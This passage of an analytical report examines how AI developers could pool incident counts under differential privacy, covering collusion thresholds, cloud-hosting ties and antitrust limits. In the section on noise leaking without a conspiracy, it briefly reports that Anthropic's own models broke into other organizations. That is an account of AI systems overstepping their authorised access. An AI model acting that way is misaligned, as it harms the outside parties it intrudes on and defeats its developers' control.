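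If each of the five developers adds a fifth of the noise variance, a developer who subtracts its own share from the published result leaves only 80% of the intended variance. With geometric shares designed for ε = 1, the actual ε against that developer is about 1.21. This loss of privacy is small, but every developer can cause it each quarter without breaking any rule or leaving a trace.

A pool could easily make this mistake by copying the Gaussian designs that Fu and Wang describe, which divide the variance by the total number of parties. This is the same as setting t = 0. It would be safe if the only reader were someone who added no noise, such as a regulator that never passed the total on. But the developers want to learn from the total, so the lowest realistic threshold is t = 1.

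An aggregator that joins a coalition doesn't count toward the collusion threshold, because it contributes no noise that the coalition could subtract. Two developers colluding with the aggregator still count as t = 2.

### When more developers collude than the pool planned for

Some noise remains even when a coalition larger than t forms. If the developers designed their noise shares for h honest members but only h′ are honest, the variance that the coalition can't subtract is σ²h′/h.

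For Gaussian noise, the clearest way to express the loss is through ρ, the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. The formula that Sedimo and colleagues use for their noise implies that ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), so the new value is

$$\rho'=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2 h'/h}=\rho\,\frac{h}{h'}$$

If the design assumed four honest developers and only two remain, ρ doubles. The next table shows the effect on a pool that planned for four honest developers and ε = 1. The Gaussian column uses δ = 10⁻⁶ and the same conversion from ρ to ε as Sedimo and colleagues. The geometric column comes from comparing the probabilities of neighboring values of the remaining noise. The final column applies to geometric shares and assumes the observer starts with a probability of 50%.

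| Developers actually honest | Increase in ρ | ε with Gaussian shares | ε with geometric shares | Highest probability that an incident happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.33 times | 1.16 | 1.27 | 78% |
| 2 | 2 times | 1.42 | 1.68 | 84% |
| 1 | 4 times | 2.03 | 2.37 | 91% |

Geometric shares lose their protection somewhat faster, which offsets a little of their advantage in accuracy. With either kind of noise, protection falls gradually, and it can't fall below the level in the last row as long as the developer being protected keeps its own noise secret.

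Some well-known systems have an ε higher than 2.37. Pagh and Stausholm cite values of 6 for Apple's macOS, 14 for iOS 10 and up to 19.6 for the US Census Bureau. They warn that these figures are not directly comparable with the ε of a single total, because some cover one person's data and others cover many published statistics. A developer worried about a lawsuit would probably care more about the 91%.

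Threshold secret sharing, a standard way to protect keys and data, splits a secret into pieces held by several parties. A group needs a set number of pieces to reconstruct the secret and learns nothing about it with fewer. Suppose any three of the five developers can reconstruct the others' masks. Two colluding developers learn only the noisy total, but three can decrypt every company's noisy count.

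Even then, the noise limits the damage. If the encryption holds, three colluders see only the sum of the other two companies' counts, with two shares of noise in it. If they can decrypt the counts separately, each count contains only one share, and ε in the pool from the table would rise from 1.68 to 2.37. The colluders would also have a separate estimate for each rival, which they couldn't get from the sum.

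The zero-sum masks in the scheme by Shi and colleagues have no collusion threshold. Colluding developers learn only the sum of the other developers' noisy counts, however many collude. But the scheme needs a message from every developer.

### Tolerating absences as well as collusion

If five companies required a count from every member each quarter, any member could block publication by not submitting one, perhaps in a quarter when its own record was bad. A protocol that can finish without everyone would prevent this, but it would give weaker protection against collusion.

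A recent theorem shows how the two goals conflict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, study a group that computes a sum without a server. At least U users stay to the end, and any user may collude with up to T others. Li and colleagues consider two-round protocols whose security doesn't depend on limits to an attacker's computing power. They prove that such a protocol is impossible if

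$$U\;\le\;T+1$$

and possible otherwise. T leaves out the user who is doing the colluding, so the whole coalition has T + 1 members. In other words, the users who are certain to stay must outnumber the largest coalition.

If any three of five developers can finish the computation for whichever companies took part, three colluders can finish it twice, once for all five companies and once without a particular rival. Subtracting one result from the other gives them that rival's submission. Cryptographic assumptions probably wouldn't protect a protocol that worked this way, because the attack doesn't involve breaking a code.

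With five developers, the theorem allows protection against a coalition of two if at least three developers stay to the end. Protection against a coalition of three requires at least four to stay, so only one can drop out.

Shi and colleagues encountered the same conflict. They list missing participants as an open problem and note that an aggregator able to recover from an absence could also compute partial totals when everyone is present.

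Developers must also add more noise if some of them may be absent. If up to two of the five may collude and another may be missing, only two are certain to add noise and keep it secret, so each developer must add noise with variance σ²/2. When all five take part, the multiplier is then 1.58 instead of 1.29. Tolerating one absence therefore reduces accuracy as much as tolerating a third colluder.

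### When all the others may collude

At its most cautious, a developer assumes that all of its rivals are working together. Then h = 1, and its own noise alone must protect it. Shi and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of their scheme and find that the error grows with √n.

When the protocol must protect against n − 1 colluders, encryption no longer improves accuracy. Each company adds a full draw of noise, as it would if it published its noisy count openly, so the total is equally noisy either way. Beimel and colleagues note that protocols of this kind protect against n − 1 colluders without any secure channels. Five developers who insisted on t = 4 could therefore drop the cryptography and each post a noisy count on a website, with the same worst-case guarantee.

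They would still lose something by doing so. If nobody colluded, encryption would let a curious rival see only the total, and noise from four other companies would protect each figure in it. With Gaussian noise, ρ would be a quarter of the value the pool had planned for.

Beimel and colleagues also describe a version for yes-or-no questions, known as randomized response. The developers might ask how many of them had at least one incident in a certain category. Each answers truthfully with probability 0.5 + α and gives the opposite answer otherwise, where

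$$\alpha=\frac{\varepsilon}{4+2\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 1, α is one sixth, so a third of the answers are false on average. If k developers answer yes, the bias-corrected estimate of the true number is 3k − 5. With five developers, the only possible estimates are −5, −2, 1, 4, 7 and 10, although the true number must be between 0 and 5. The estimate's standard deviation is about 3.2, whereas always guessing 2.5 would never be off by more than 2.5.

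The method works much better with more people. Among 10,000 participants, the standard deviation would be about 141, or 1.4% of the group.

### What the lower bounds rule out

Two sets of theorems limit how far a cleverer protocol could avoid the extra noise, but they rule out less than a reader might expect from their titles.

The main theorem of Beimel and colleagues covers participants who each hold a 0 or a 1, follow the protocol, and communicate in a fixed pattern over ℓ rounds. The guarantee must hold against every coalition of up to t, with ε at most 1, and may not rely on cryptographic assumptions. If the participants send at most n(t + 1)/4 messages in total, then with at least some constant probability the error is at least

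$$\frac{c\,\sqrt n}{\varepsilon\,\ell\sqrt{\log \ell}}$$

where c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

In their proof, Beimel and colleagues call a participant "lonely" if it exchanges messages with at most t others. Those others could collude and together see everything the participant sends, so it must protect itself with its own noise, as it would if it published its answer openly. With so few messages, at least half of the participants are lonely, and their noise adds up to an error that grows with √n.

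For five developers and t = 2, the limit of n(t + 1)/4 is 3.75 messages. Even the simplest protocol, in which four companies send their figures to the fifth and it sends the total back to each, takes eight messages. The theorem as stated is therefore almost uninformative for such a small pool.

A developer is lonely if it communicates with t or fewer of the others. With five developers, each can avoid this at t = 2 by communicating with at least three of the other four, which is easy to arrange. At t = 3 it must communicate with all four. At t = 4 every developer is lonely, because it has only four possible partners. Without cryptographic assumptions, each must then protect itself, however many messages they exchange.

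Chan, Shi and Song (2012), in *Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-party Aggregation*, remove the result's dependence on the number of rounds. They show that the error must be of order √n if the participants have too few communication partners. The same holds if everyone communicates only with an untrusted server, however many messages or rounds they use.

The lower bounds apply to guarantees that hold against attackers with unlimited computing power. They don't contradict the 2011 scheme that the same three researchers helped to design, because that scheme relies on a cryptographic assumption. Its error doesn't grow with n, even though everyone communicates only with an untrusted aggregator. Beimel and colleagues note that their own theorem is limited in the same way, and they give an encrypted protocol to which it doesn't apply.

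Neither result, then, means that five developers who accept ordinary cryptography must accept the √(n/h) multiplier. The multiplier arises because each developer draws its own share of the noise and knows what it drew. If a secure computation sampled the noise jointly, so that no developer knew any of it, a single draw could be enough even if four of the five colluded.

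## How many of the developers can be counted as independent

As long as each developer draws its own noise, the collusion threshold t is a guess about how many of them will keep it secret. The protocol can't check this guess, because the published total is the same whether every developer kept its noise secret or three of them shared theirs with each other.

The mathematical papers take the threshold t as given, so the developers would have to choose its value themselves. They could start by listing everyone who might obtain each developer's noise share, including cloud hosts, software suppliers, courts and intruders. They should set t to at least the largest number of noise shares that any plausible group of these parties could collect. That number can easily exceed the number of companies that would agree to conspire.

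### How noise can leak without a conspiracy

A breach is the most obvious way for a developer to lose its independence. A stolen noise share harms the other members as much as one its owner gave away, and the owner may not notice the theft. Anthropic took months to find out that its own models had broken into other organizations.

A court order could expose several developers' shares at once. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers sued the four companies in one antitrust case in September 2026. Suppose these four and Meta had run a pool designed to withstand two colluders, with geometric noise and ε = 1. If the court made all four defendants hand over their counts and noise, the plaintiffs could subtract them from the total. By the formulas for geometric shares, they would get Meta's exact count about 75% of the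 time, although Meta isn't a party to the case. Only a threshold of four colluders would have accounted for such an order, though a judge might well refuse the request or restrict who could see the answer.

Regulators can also demand records. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) reports, citing an anonymous official, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI.

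The developers could reduce these risks by deleting their noise as soon as the pool publishes a total. In the scheme by Shi and colleagues, they would also have to replace their keys every quarter and destroy the old ones, because each developer normally keeps the same key for many periods. Anyone with the key and the developer's message can work out the developer's noisy count. Subtracting the true count, which the developer will have in its own records, gives the noise. A legal duty to preserve evidence might forbid the developers from destroying their keys.

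Relying on one software supplier could do more damage than any single breach. If all five developers drew their noise with the same program and its random numbers were predictable, anyone who knew of the flaw could reconstruct every share. No choice of t protects against this, so the developers should probably write or check the noise software independently.

Irregular, a company that tests models for at least four developers, would know many of their true counts. That knowledge alone would not weaken the privacy guarantee, which holds even if an observer knows every other developer's figures. Irregular would weaken the guarantee only if it also learned the noise, for example by running the pool's software.

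Staff who change employer pose a small risk if the software draws and deletes the noise without showing it to anyone. An engineer who copied a key could do more harm, because the key works until the pool stops using it.

### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

Some developers also own shares in competitors and rent computing capacity to them. Anthropic's ties are unusually well documented because it had to disclose them when it went public in November 2026. Amazon held 14.6% of the company at the offering and Google held 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both rent computing capacity to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and sell competing models. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Microsoft also resells Claude and bought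 Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside the offering.

Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic give them little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting stock, while a company formed by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Google has other leverage, though. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

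Whether a developer's noise stays secret depends more on who hosts the developer's systems than on who owns the developer. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may gain insight into its operations that could help their competing businesses.

Suppose Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI form a pool designed for two colluders and ε = 1, but Anthropic draws its noise on Google's servers and Google can read it. Google then knows two of the five noise shares, so the pool has four independent participants. If Google colludes with OpenAI, they know three shares, and only Meta and SpaceXAI still have secret noise. With geometric shares, the actual ε for Meta and SpaceXAI rises to about 1.4. An observer who initially thought a particular incident had a 50% chance of having happened could become 80% sure of it, compared with 73% under the original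 plan.

Meta and SpaceXAI would lose this protection because of a hosting contract between two of their rivals, which they probably couldn't inspect. To restore it, the pool would have to set t at 3, which would raise the noise multiplier from 1.29 to 1.58. Anthropic might gain nothing from the change, because if Google could read Anthropic's noise, it could probably read Anthropic's incident records too.

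All of this is hypothetical. Google would risk very large cloud contracts by reading its customers' data, and learning a few competitors' incident counts seems a poor reason to do so. Anthropic could also easily avoid the problem by drawing its noise on an offline laptop, since a quarter's noise consists of perhaps a few dozen small whole numbers. But the other members would have to trust that Anthropic had done this or send an auditor to check.

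### What a coalition would gain

The more members collude, the more they can learn about the others' counts. The following table shows calculations for the same five-member pool, without the hosting problem, after the coalition has subtracted its own members' noisy counts from the total.

| Developers in the coalition | What they can estimate | Standard deviation of the remaining noise | Chance that the estimate is exact |
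|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of four rivals | 1.6 | 38% |
| 2 | Sum of three rivals | 1.4 | 46% |
| 3 | Sum of two rivals | 1.1 | 58% |
| 4 | One rival's count | 0.8 | 75% |

If two of the five developers collude, they learn little about any particular rival unless the sum is close to zero. If four collude, they can estimate the fifth's record fairly well, while the fifth learns nothing comparable about them. A developer that suspects the others of colluding may therefore want to join them, if only to avoid being left out.

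Each colluder gives up some of its own confidentiality. It only has to tell its partners its noisy count, but with noise shares this small, that number equals its true count 75% of the time. The reward may also be modest. A rival's incident count could help a company win over a nervous customer, but it would reveal less about the rival's next model than the details in a full report.

The bigger problem is that nobody outside the coalition can tell from the published totals that it exists.

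### What might hold developers back

*Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, a survey by Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), covers companies that train a shared machine learning model without pooling their data. Huang and colleagues expect such companies to pursue their own interests but also to think long term, which makes lasting cooperation more feasible. They point out that companies can negotiate the terms themselves and enforce them by contract.

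They consider security a less serious issue among companies than among phones, because attackers are less likely to take over a company. This is only limited reassurance for a pool of AI developers, because their discussion of security is about participants who corrupt the shared model, whereas colluders in a pool can submit correct data.

The threat of losing the pool is also a weaker deterrent when collusion is unlikely to be caught. If a coalition has a 5% chance of being caught and the only penalty is the end of the pool, the pool's future value to each colluder must be at least 20 times that colluder's gain to deter collusion. Repeated dealing may also help the colluders, because they get to know and trust each other.

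A contract can add damages to that penalty. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum have already signed an information-sharing agreement, so asking rivals to sign one is realistic. Auditors could check where each company draws its noise, who can reach the keys and whether the software deletes what it should. Audits would work fairly well against careless hosting and poor security, but they couldn't rule out two executives colluding over the phone.

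If members leave because they distrust the others, the pool also gets less accurate for those who stay. If t stays at 2, the noise multiplier rises from 1.29 with five developers to 1.41 with four and 1.73 with three.

Given these ties, three seems the lowest defensible threshold for the example pool, unless Anthropic can show that its noise is never on Google's servers. Developers who are more worried about lawsuits might prefer four, which adds more noise but means no company has to judge its rivals' conduct.

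### What the former US safety zone protected

Competition law has its own test for when rivals can safely share statistics. Until 2023, US agencies promised not to challenge certain surveys of prices and wages in health care, except in extraordinary circumstances. The Justice Department and FTC's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* set out the conditions of this "safety zone":

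- A third party had to manage the survey.
- The data had to be more than three months old.
- At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic, with none accounting for more than 25% of it.
- Recipients must not be able to identify any provider's figures from the results.

The Justice Department later applied the same conditions in other industries, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Senior DOJ Antitrust Official Announces Withdrawal of Information Exchange Guidelines*.

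The safety zone existed to protect customers by making it harder for competitors to coordinate prices or wages, while a collusion threshold protects contributors from one another, so a pool could satisfy either one without the other. An exact total from five equal-sized contributors could meet the safety zone's numerical conditions and still let any four of them work out the fifth's figure. A pool with enough noise to withstand four colluders could still help all five companies coordinate, because they might care only about the industry total.

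The 25% limit would also be hard to apply to rare incidents. In the earlier example of 3, 0, 4, 1 and 7 incidents, two developers exceed it. Any category with fewer than four incidents would fail, because even one incident would be more than a quarter of the total. And if encryption hides each developer's count, checking the limit would require an extra computation, whose result would reveal something about the counts.

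The three-month delay would have been a serious problem for the developers in 2026, because the table could not have included the Hugging Face breach until October.

The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, describing it as too permissive on information sharing and other subjects (*Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements*). The FTC withdrew it too that July, by a 3–0 vote, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ in Withdrawing Health Care Antitrust Guidance* (2023).

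McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* summarizes the reasons Doha Mekki, then a senior antitrust official, gave for the change. Mekki argued that using a third party doesn't remove the harm and can make it worse, that AI can make old data more valuable to competitors, and that five participants are not necessarily enough, especially if together they have a large share of the market. The last objection applies directly to the leading AI developers.

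### The current rules and the 2026 lawsuit

In December 2024 the agencies also rescinded their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for ideas on what should replace them. They had not released a draft at that point, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. DLA Piper (2026) lists information and data sharing among the topics on which the agencies requested comments by April 24.

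Four days after the agencies opened that inquiry, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in a lawsuit over frozen potato products, whose makers allegedly shared sensitive information through a data analytics platform. McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with SOI* explains that the department doesn't presume an exchange is lawful just because the data are anonymized and backward-looking. In the department's view, courts should look at the facts of each case and ask whether the exchange harms competition. Adding noise to a pool's totals might help its legal case, but wouldn't be enough to show that the exchange is lawful.

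Safety cooperation can quickly become an antitrust dispute. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow AI development together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. As Huamani notes, the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

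Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the company would not wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

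An incident pool is a much smaller step than an agreement to slow down, and the complaint isn't about an incident pool. But if the same companies did have such an agreement, plaintiffs could argue that regular incident figures helped the companies monitor it.

A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for one so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The term "moat-digging" suggests that the administration sees the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

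The developers may not need an antitrust exemption for a table of past incidents. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. They were answering a question about coordinated slowdowns, so they could well be more relaxed about incident counts. One of them doubted that the law allows agencies to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. The developers would therefore be safer arguing that the pool doesn't restrict competition at all than arguing that safety justifies the restriction.

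Several of the experts mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. Under the old health care policy, the agencies promised to answer requests about surveys within 90 days. The *Buist* plaintiffs have shown that even asking for permission can end up in a complaint, but developers could make a much narrower request than Amodei's, asking to publish noisy counts of past incidents for everyone to read, with no discussion of future models or release dates.

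## Protecting one incident or protecting a whole company

Most of the calculations so far have been for noise that protects a single incident. A developer may want to hide much more, such as having had more incidents than any of its rivals. The noise this requires can be larger than the total the pool wants to publish.

An ε of 1 therefore means little until the developers specify what it protects, which *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls the privacy unit. Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025) argue in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* that changing the unit changes what differential privacy means, and that such choices are one reason companies find it hard to use.

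### Two kinds of neighboring datasets

Researchers call D and D′, the two datasets in the definition of differential privacy, neighbors.

For incident-level privacy, D′ is D with one incident report added or removed. This corresponds to what NIST, the US standards agency, calls *event-level privacy*, which protects a single event, such as one transaction. For company-level privacy, D′ can differ from D in any or all of one developer's reports, while everyone else's stay the same. *Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) defines user-level privacy in the same way, with a user in place of a developer.

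Changing one report is one way of changing a developer's data, so company-level privacy at a given ε guarantees incident-level privacy at the same ε, but not the reverse.

Shi and colleagues define their guarantee for a participant's whole entry, so their scheme can protect a whole company, but only if Δ covers the largest change a company could make to the total. With Δ = 1, as in most of the earlier calculations, it protects one incident.

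Protecting one incident can mean hiding whether it happened or hiding which category it belongs to. Adding or removing an incident changes one cell of the table by one, so Δ is 1. Moving it to another category subtracts one from one cell and adds one to another, so Δ is 2 and the noise doubles.

### From one incident to twenty

Suppose five developers have 12, 7, 20, 3 and 9 incidents in a quarter, 51 in total. These numbers are invented, and the results below are calculated from them. With incident-level privacy, ε = 1 and geometric noise, the published total has a standard deviation of about 1.4, or 1.5 if the pool tolerates one colluder under the √(n/h) rule. The published total will usually fall between 48 and 54, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

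The developer with 20 incidents gets much less out of this. To see how much its record affects the result, start with the full dataset D₀ and remove its reports one at a time, giving D₁, D₂ and so on. Each step changes one incident, so the guarantee applies at each step:

$$\Pr(M(D_0)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(M(D_1)\in S)\le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr(M(D_2)\in S)\le\dots\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr(M(D_k)\in S)$$

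A guarantee of ε for one incident becomes kε for k incidents, a property called group privacy. With ε = 1, the developer with 20 incidents has a bound of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

If rivals know the other four counts, the actual protection can be as weak as this bound allows, as in the earlier example of a developer with 7 incidents.

In guarantees with a δ, δ also grows with each additional incident. If ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for one incident, δ exceeds 1 for 15 incidents, and the guarantee then provides no protection. Gaussian noise allows a better calculation with ρ. Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025), in *DPolicy*, explain that ρ grows with the square of the number of incidents, so for 20 incidents it is 400 times as large. By the conversion used earlier, that gives an ε of about 27. *AdaPrivate-TS* (2026), which studies algorithms that learn from users' choices, calls this quadratic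 growth impractical beyond five events per user.

The following table shows how sure an observer could become that a developer had its true number of incidents rather than some lower number. The observer starts out 50% sure and knows every other developer's count.

| Incidents the developer wants to hide | Noise scaled to 1 incident | Noise scaled to 20 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 51% |
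| 3 | 95% | 54% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 56% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 62% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 73% |

Incident-level privacy therefore gives the weakest protection to the developer with the most incidents to hide, which is also the developer most likely to stay out of the pool.

### Noise that hides a whole company

Company-level privacy needs a limit on how many incidents each company can report, because otherwise one company could change the total by any amount and no finite amount of noise would be enough. Suppose the companies agree on a cap of 20. A company with 26 incidents then submits 20, and Δ, the most that one company can change the total, is 20.

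| Protected unit | Trusted curator | One colluder tolerated | Four colluders tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident (Δ = 1) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| One company, capped at 20 (Δ = 20) | 28 | 32 | 63 |

These figures are standard deviations, and the true total is 51. Even with a trusted curator, the 95% range would run from about −9 to 111.

A reader might estimate the true total more accurately by ignoring the published number. If each developer's count were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, the true total would vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 13.5. Always guessing 50 would then be closer, on average, than trusting a published total with noise of 32. Combining the guess and the published total in the best proportions would only reduce the typical error from 13.5 to 12.4.

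It is tempting to think that the problem would go away with more incidents, but it doesn't. For a large cap C, the standard deviation of the noise is about √2·C/ε, while the largest possible total for n developers is nC. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,C/\varepsilon}{nC}=\frac{\sqrt2}{n\,\varepsilon}$$

With company-level privacy, the noise and the largest possible total both grow in proportion to the cap. For five developers and ε = 1, the noise is about 28% of that total, whatever the cap. If every developer had ten times as many incidents and the cap rose to 200, the actual total would be 510 and the noise 283. With incident-level privacy, the noise would stay at 1.4, which is negligible relative to 510.

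The figure falls to 14% with ten companies and below 3% with fifty. However, that percentage compares the noise with the largest possible total, and small companies may have few incidents to add. If 45 firms with one incident each joined the five developers, the total would rise to 96, but the noise would still be 28 because the cap has to cover the largest developer.

### Choosing a cap

The developers could reduce the noise by lowering the cap, but this would leave out incidents. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) likewise divides the error into a bias from clipping the data and the noise added afterwards. The next table applies this division to the example with one colluder tolerated. The last column combines bias and noise into a root-mean-square error.

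| Cap | Total after capping | Incidents left out | Standard deviation of the noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 28 | 8 | 29 |
| 10 | 39 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 15 | 46 | 5 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 51 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 40 | 51 | 0 | 63 | 63 |

Even with the best cap, 10, the typical error is 39% of the true total. The developers couldn't have known that 10 was best, because they have to choose the cap without looking at the counts. If they set it to the largest count in the data, the cap would reveal that one of them had exactly 20 incidents. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) offers ways to choose a good cap, with an error at most about twice the best achievable when the range of the data is limited. The best error here is already 20, so doubling it would make the total much less accurate.

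Capping has another drawback for a safety database. It always lowers the total, and it removes incidents only from the companies that have the most. A cap of 10 removes half of the worst developer's incidents. Averaging several quarters would reduce the noise but not this bias.

### Four releases a year

Each quarterly release covers new incidents but the same developers, so repeated releases weaken company-level privacy even if each incident is counted only once. Four releases at ε = 1 add up to ε = 4, which could raise an observer's certainty about a developer's record from 50% to 98%.

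Küchler and colleagues show how evidence accumulates: if two independent attacks each lead to a 75% belief about the same fact, combining them gives 90%. They note that organizations with regular releases often protect only one month of a person's data at a time, which assumes that observers can't easily link one month to the next. That would be a poor assumption for a pool with the same five members every quarter. They also regard the leakage to a worst-case attacker as effectively unbounded once ε reaches 7, and this pool would reach 8 in two years.

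To keep ε at 1 for a year, the developers would have to use 0.25 each quarter. With a cap of 20 and protection against one colluder, every quarterly total would have noise of about 126, more than twice the true figure. Gaussian noise grows more slowly as the number of releases increases, but it would become the better choice only after about nine releases.

The developers could instead publish once a year. With an annual cap of 80, the noise would be the same 126, but on a total of about 204. The relative error would be the same as for a single quarterly release at ε = 1, and the total would come far too late to serve as a warning. In 2026, a year-end total would have arrived months after the developers had announced their intrusions themselves.

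### Which questions still have useful answers

With incident-level privacy, the developers could still answer most questions about the total. They could see that incidents had risen from 40 to 51, or that one category had five times as many as another. Counts for categories with only a few incidents would still be unreliable.

Company-level privacy rules out nearly all of this. A doubling from 25 to 50 incidents would be undetectable, because the difference between the two published totals would have noise of about 45. The problem would be worse in a table that split the 51 incidents into 20 categories. The average cell would hold 2 or 3 incidents, but every cell would need noise of about 32, because all of a developer's incidents could fall into one category.

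The pool could still measure whether a type of failure is widespread while protecting a whole company, by counting how many developers had at least one incident in a category. Each developer answers 0 or 1, so Δ is 1 even though the answer covers all of a company's incidents in that category. With ε = 1 and one colluder tolerated, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5.

Suppose readers take a published number of 3 or more to mean that most of the five developers are affected. They will be right about 95% of the time if all five or none are affected, 88% if four or one are, and only 70% if three or two are. If the pool tolerates four colluders, the 95% falls to 81%.

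Mistakes of this kind would do fairly little harm. A false alarm would lead developers to search their logs for a few days, as Anthropic did in July 2026. But the pool could usefully answer very few such questions. Asking about 20 categories at a combined ε of 1 would again add noise of about 32, this time to numbers between 0 and 5.

The question would also have failed in July, when it mattered most. The most valuable information then was that one developer, OpenAI, had discovered a problem. If only one of five developers answers yes, readers have a 12% chance of seeing a result of 3 or more. Company-level privacy at ε = 1 is designed to stop anyone from learning much from one company's answer, so it necessarily suppresses an early warning from one company.

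A pool can't avoid these limits by asking one question with company-level privacy and then publishing a total for the same incidents with only incident-level privacy. The developer with 20 incidents would have a combined ε of 21, almost all of it from the total.

### Starting from harm

Clark, Garfinkel and claffy (2025), in *Differential Privacy, Firm-Level Data, and the Binomial Pathology*, argue that differential privacy is poorly suited to protecting corporate secrets in industry-wide statistics. In August 2025, claffy and Garfinkel (2025) presented the argument at a conference. They are not hostile to the method, which Garfinkel helped the Census Bureau deploy for the 2020 census.

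Their example resembles an incident pool, and also SCRAM, a project in which firms pooled data on their losses from cyberattacks. A hundred firms each report what fraction of their computers have the latest security patch, and a trusted curator publishes the average. One firm can change the average by at most 0.01, so with ε = 1 the published figure is within 0.03 of the truth 95% of the time. With ten firms, the margin grows to 0.3. By the same formula, the margin with five firms would be 0.6, on an average that must lie between 0 and 1.

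Raising ε restores the accuracy but removes the protection. Clark (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, calculated that ten firms would need ε = 10 to match the accuracy of a hundred firms at ε = 1. The bound would then be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and Clark concluded that in the worst case all privacy would be lost.

Clark and colleagues also describe the "binomial pathology", a harm that more noise or more firms can't prevent. An average of 0.5 reveals little about any one firm, because many combinations of answers produce it, but an average of 0 means that every firm patched nothing. Noise of 0.03 doesn't help, since everyone can still see that the whole group did badly. Firms that gave no data also suffer from guilt by association.

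Differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain why using the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they would have risen whether or not that smoker took part in the study. This view is reasonable for medical research, but it won't reassure a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary pool. Clark and colleagues note that companies may fear helping to build a case for regulating their industry. An accurate total of 51 break-ins could easily prompt another letter from a senator, and incident-level noise would not prevent that.

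They propose starting with the harm a statistic could do, adding noise to match that harm, and then calculating ε to inform others. They would also consider realistic observers instead of one who knows every figure except one. This could help a lot with five developers. An outsider who sees a total of 51 and knows no company's count can't tell which developer had 20 incidents, even though the bound is e²⁰.

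Clark and colleagues go too far when they say that someone who knows all but two of the figures would learn essentially nothing. They are discussing fractions averaged over a hundred firms. In a pool of five, an observer who knew three counts could estimate the sum of the other two quite closely.

A bigger weakness is that somebody has to predict what observers will know. A later version of *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy* itself calls pragmatic assessment of harm "fraught with failure". It acknowledges that informal schemes break down when outside data can undo them, and that dissatisfaction with such schemes led to differential privacy. A pool that judged an exact total harmless in late July 2026 would have been wrong by August 5, when three of the four companies had gone public.

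Clark and colleagues' most practical suggestion is that the curator publish how many firms had patched more than half of their computers, instead of the average. A firm in the lower group could still say that it had patched 49%. Counting how many developers had an incident in a given category applies the same idea, although they warn that small counts remain a problem and that ten firms would support only a very few groups.

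### The case for protecting only the incident

In *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) recommend that federated learning between organizations use the weaker guarantee, which protects individual records instead of whole organizations. They point out that protecting a whole organization reduces accuracy more when few organizations take part, and may be too strict when each holds a lot of data. Organizations in different jurisdictions may also need different levels of privacy, so Liu and colleagues let each one choose its own ε.

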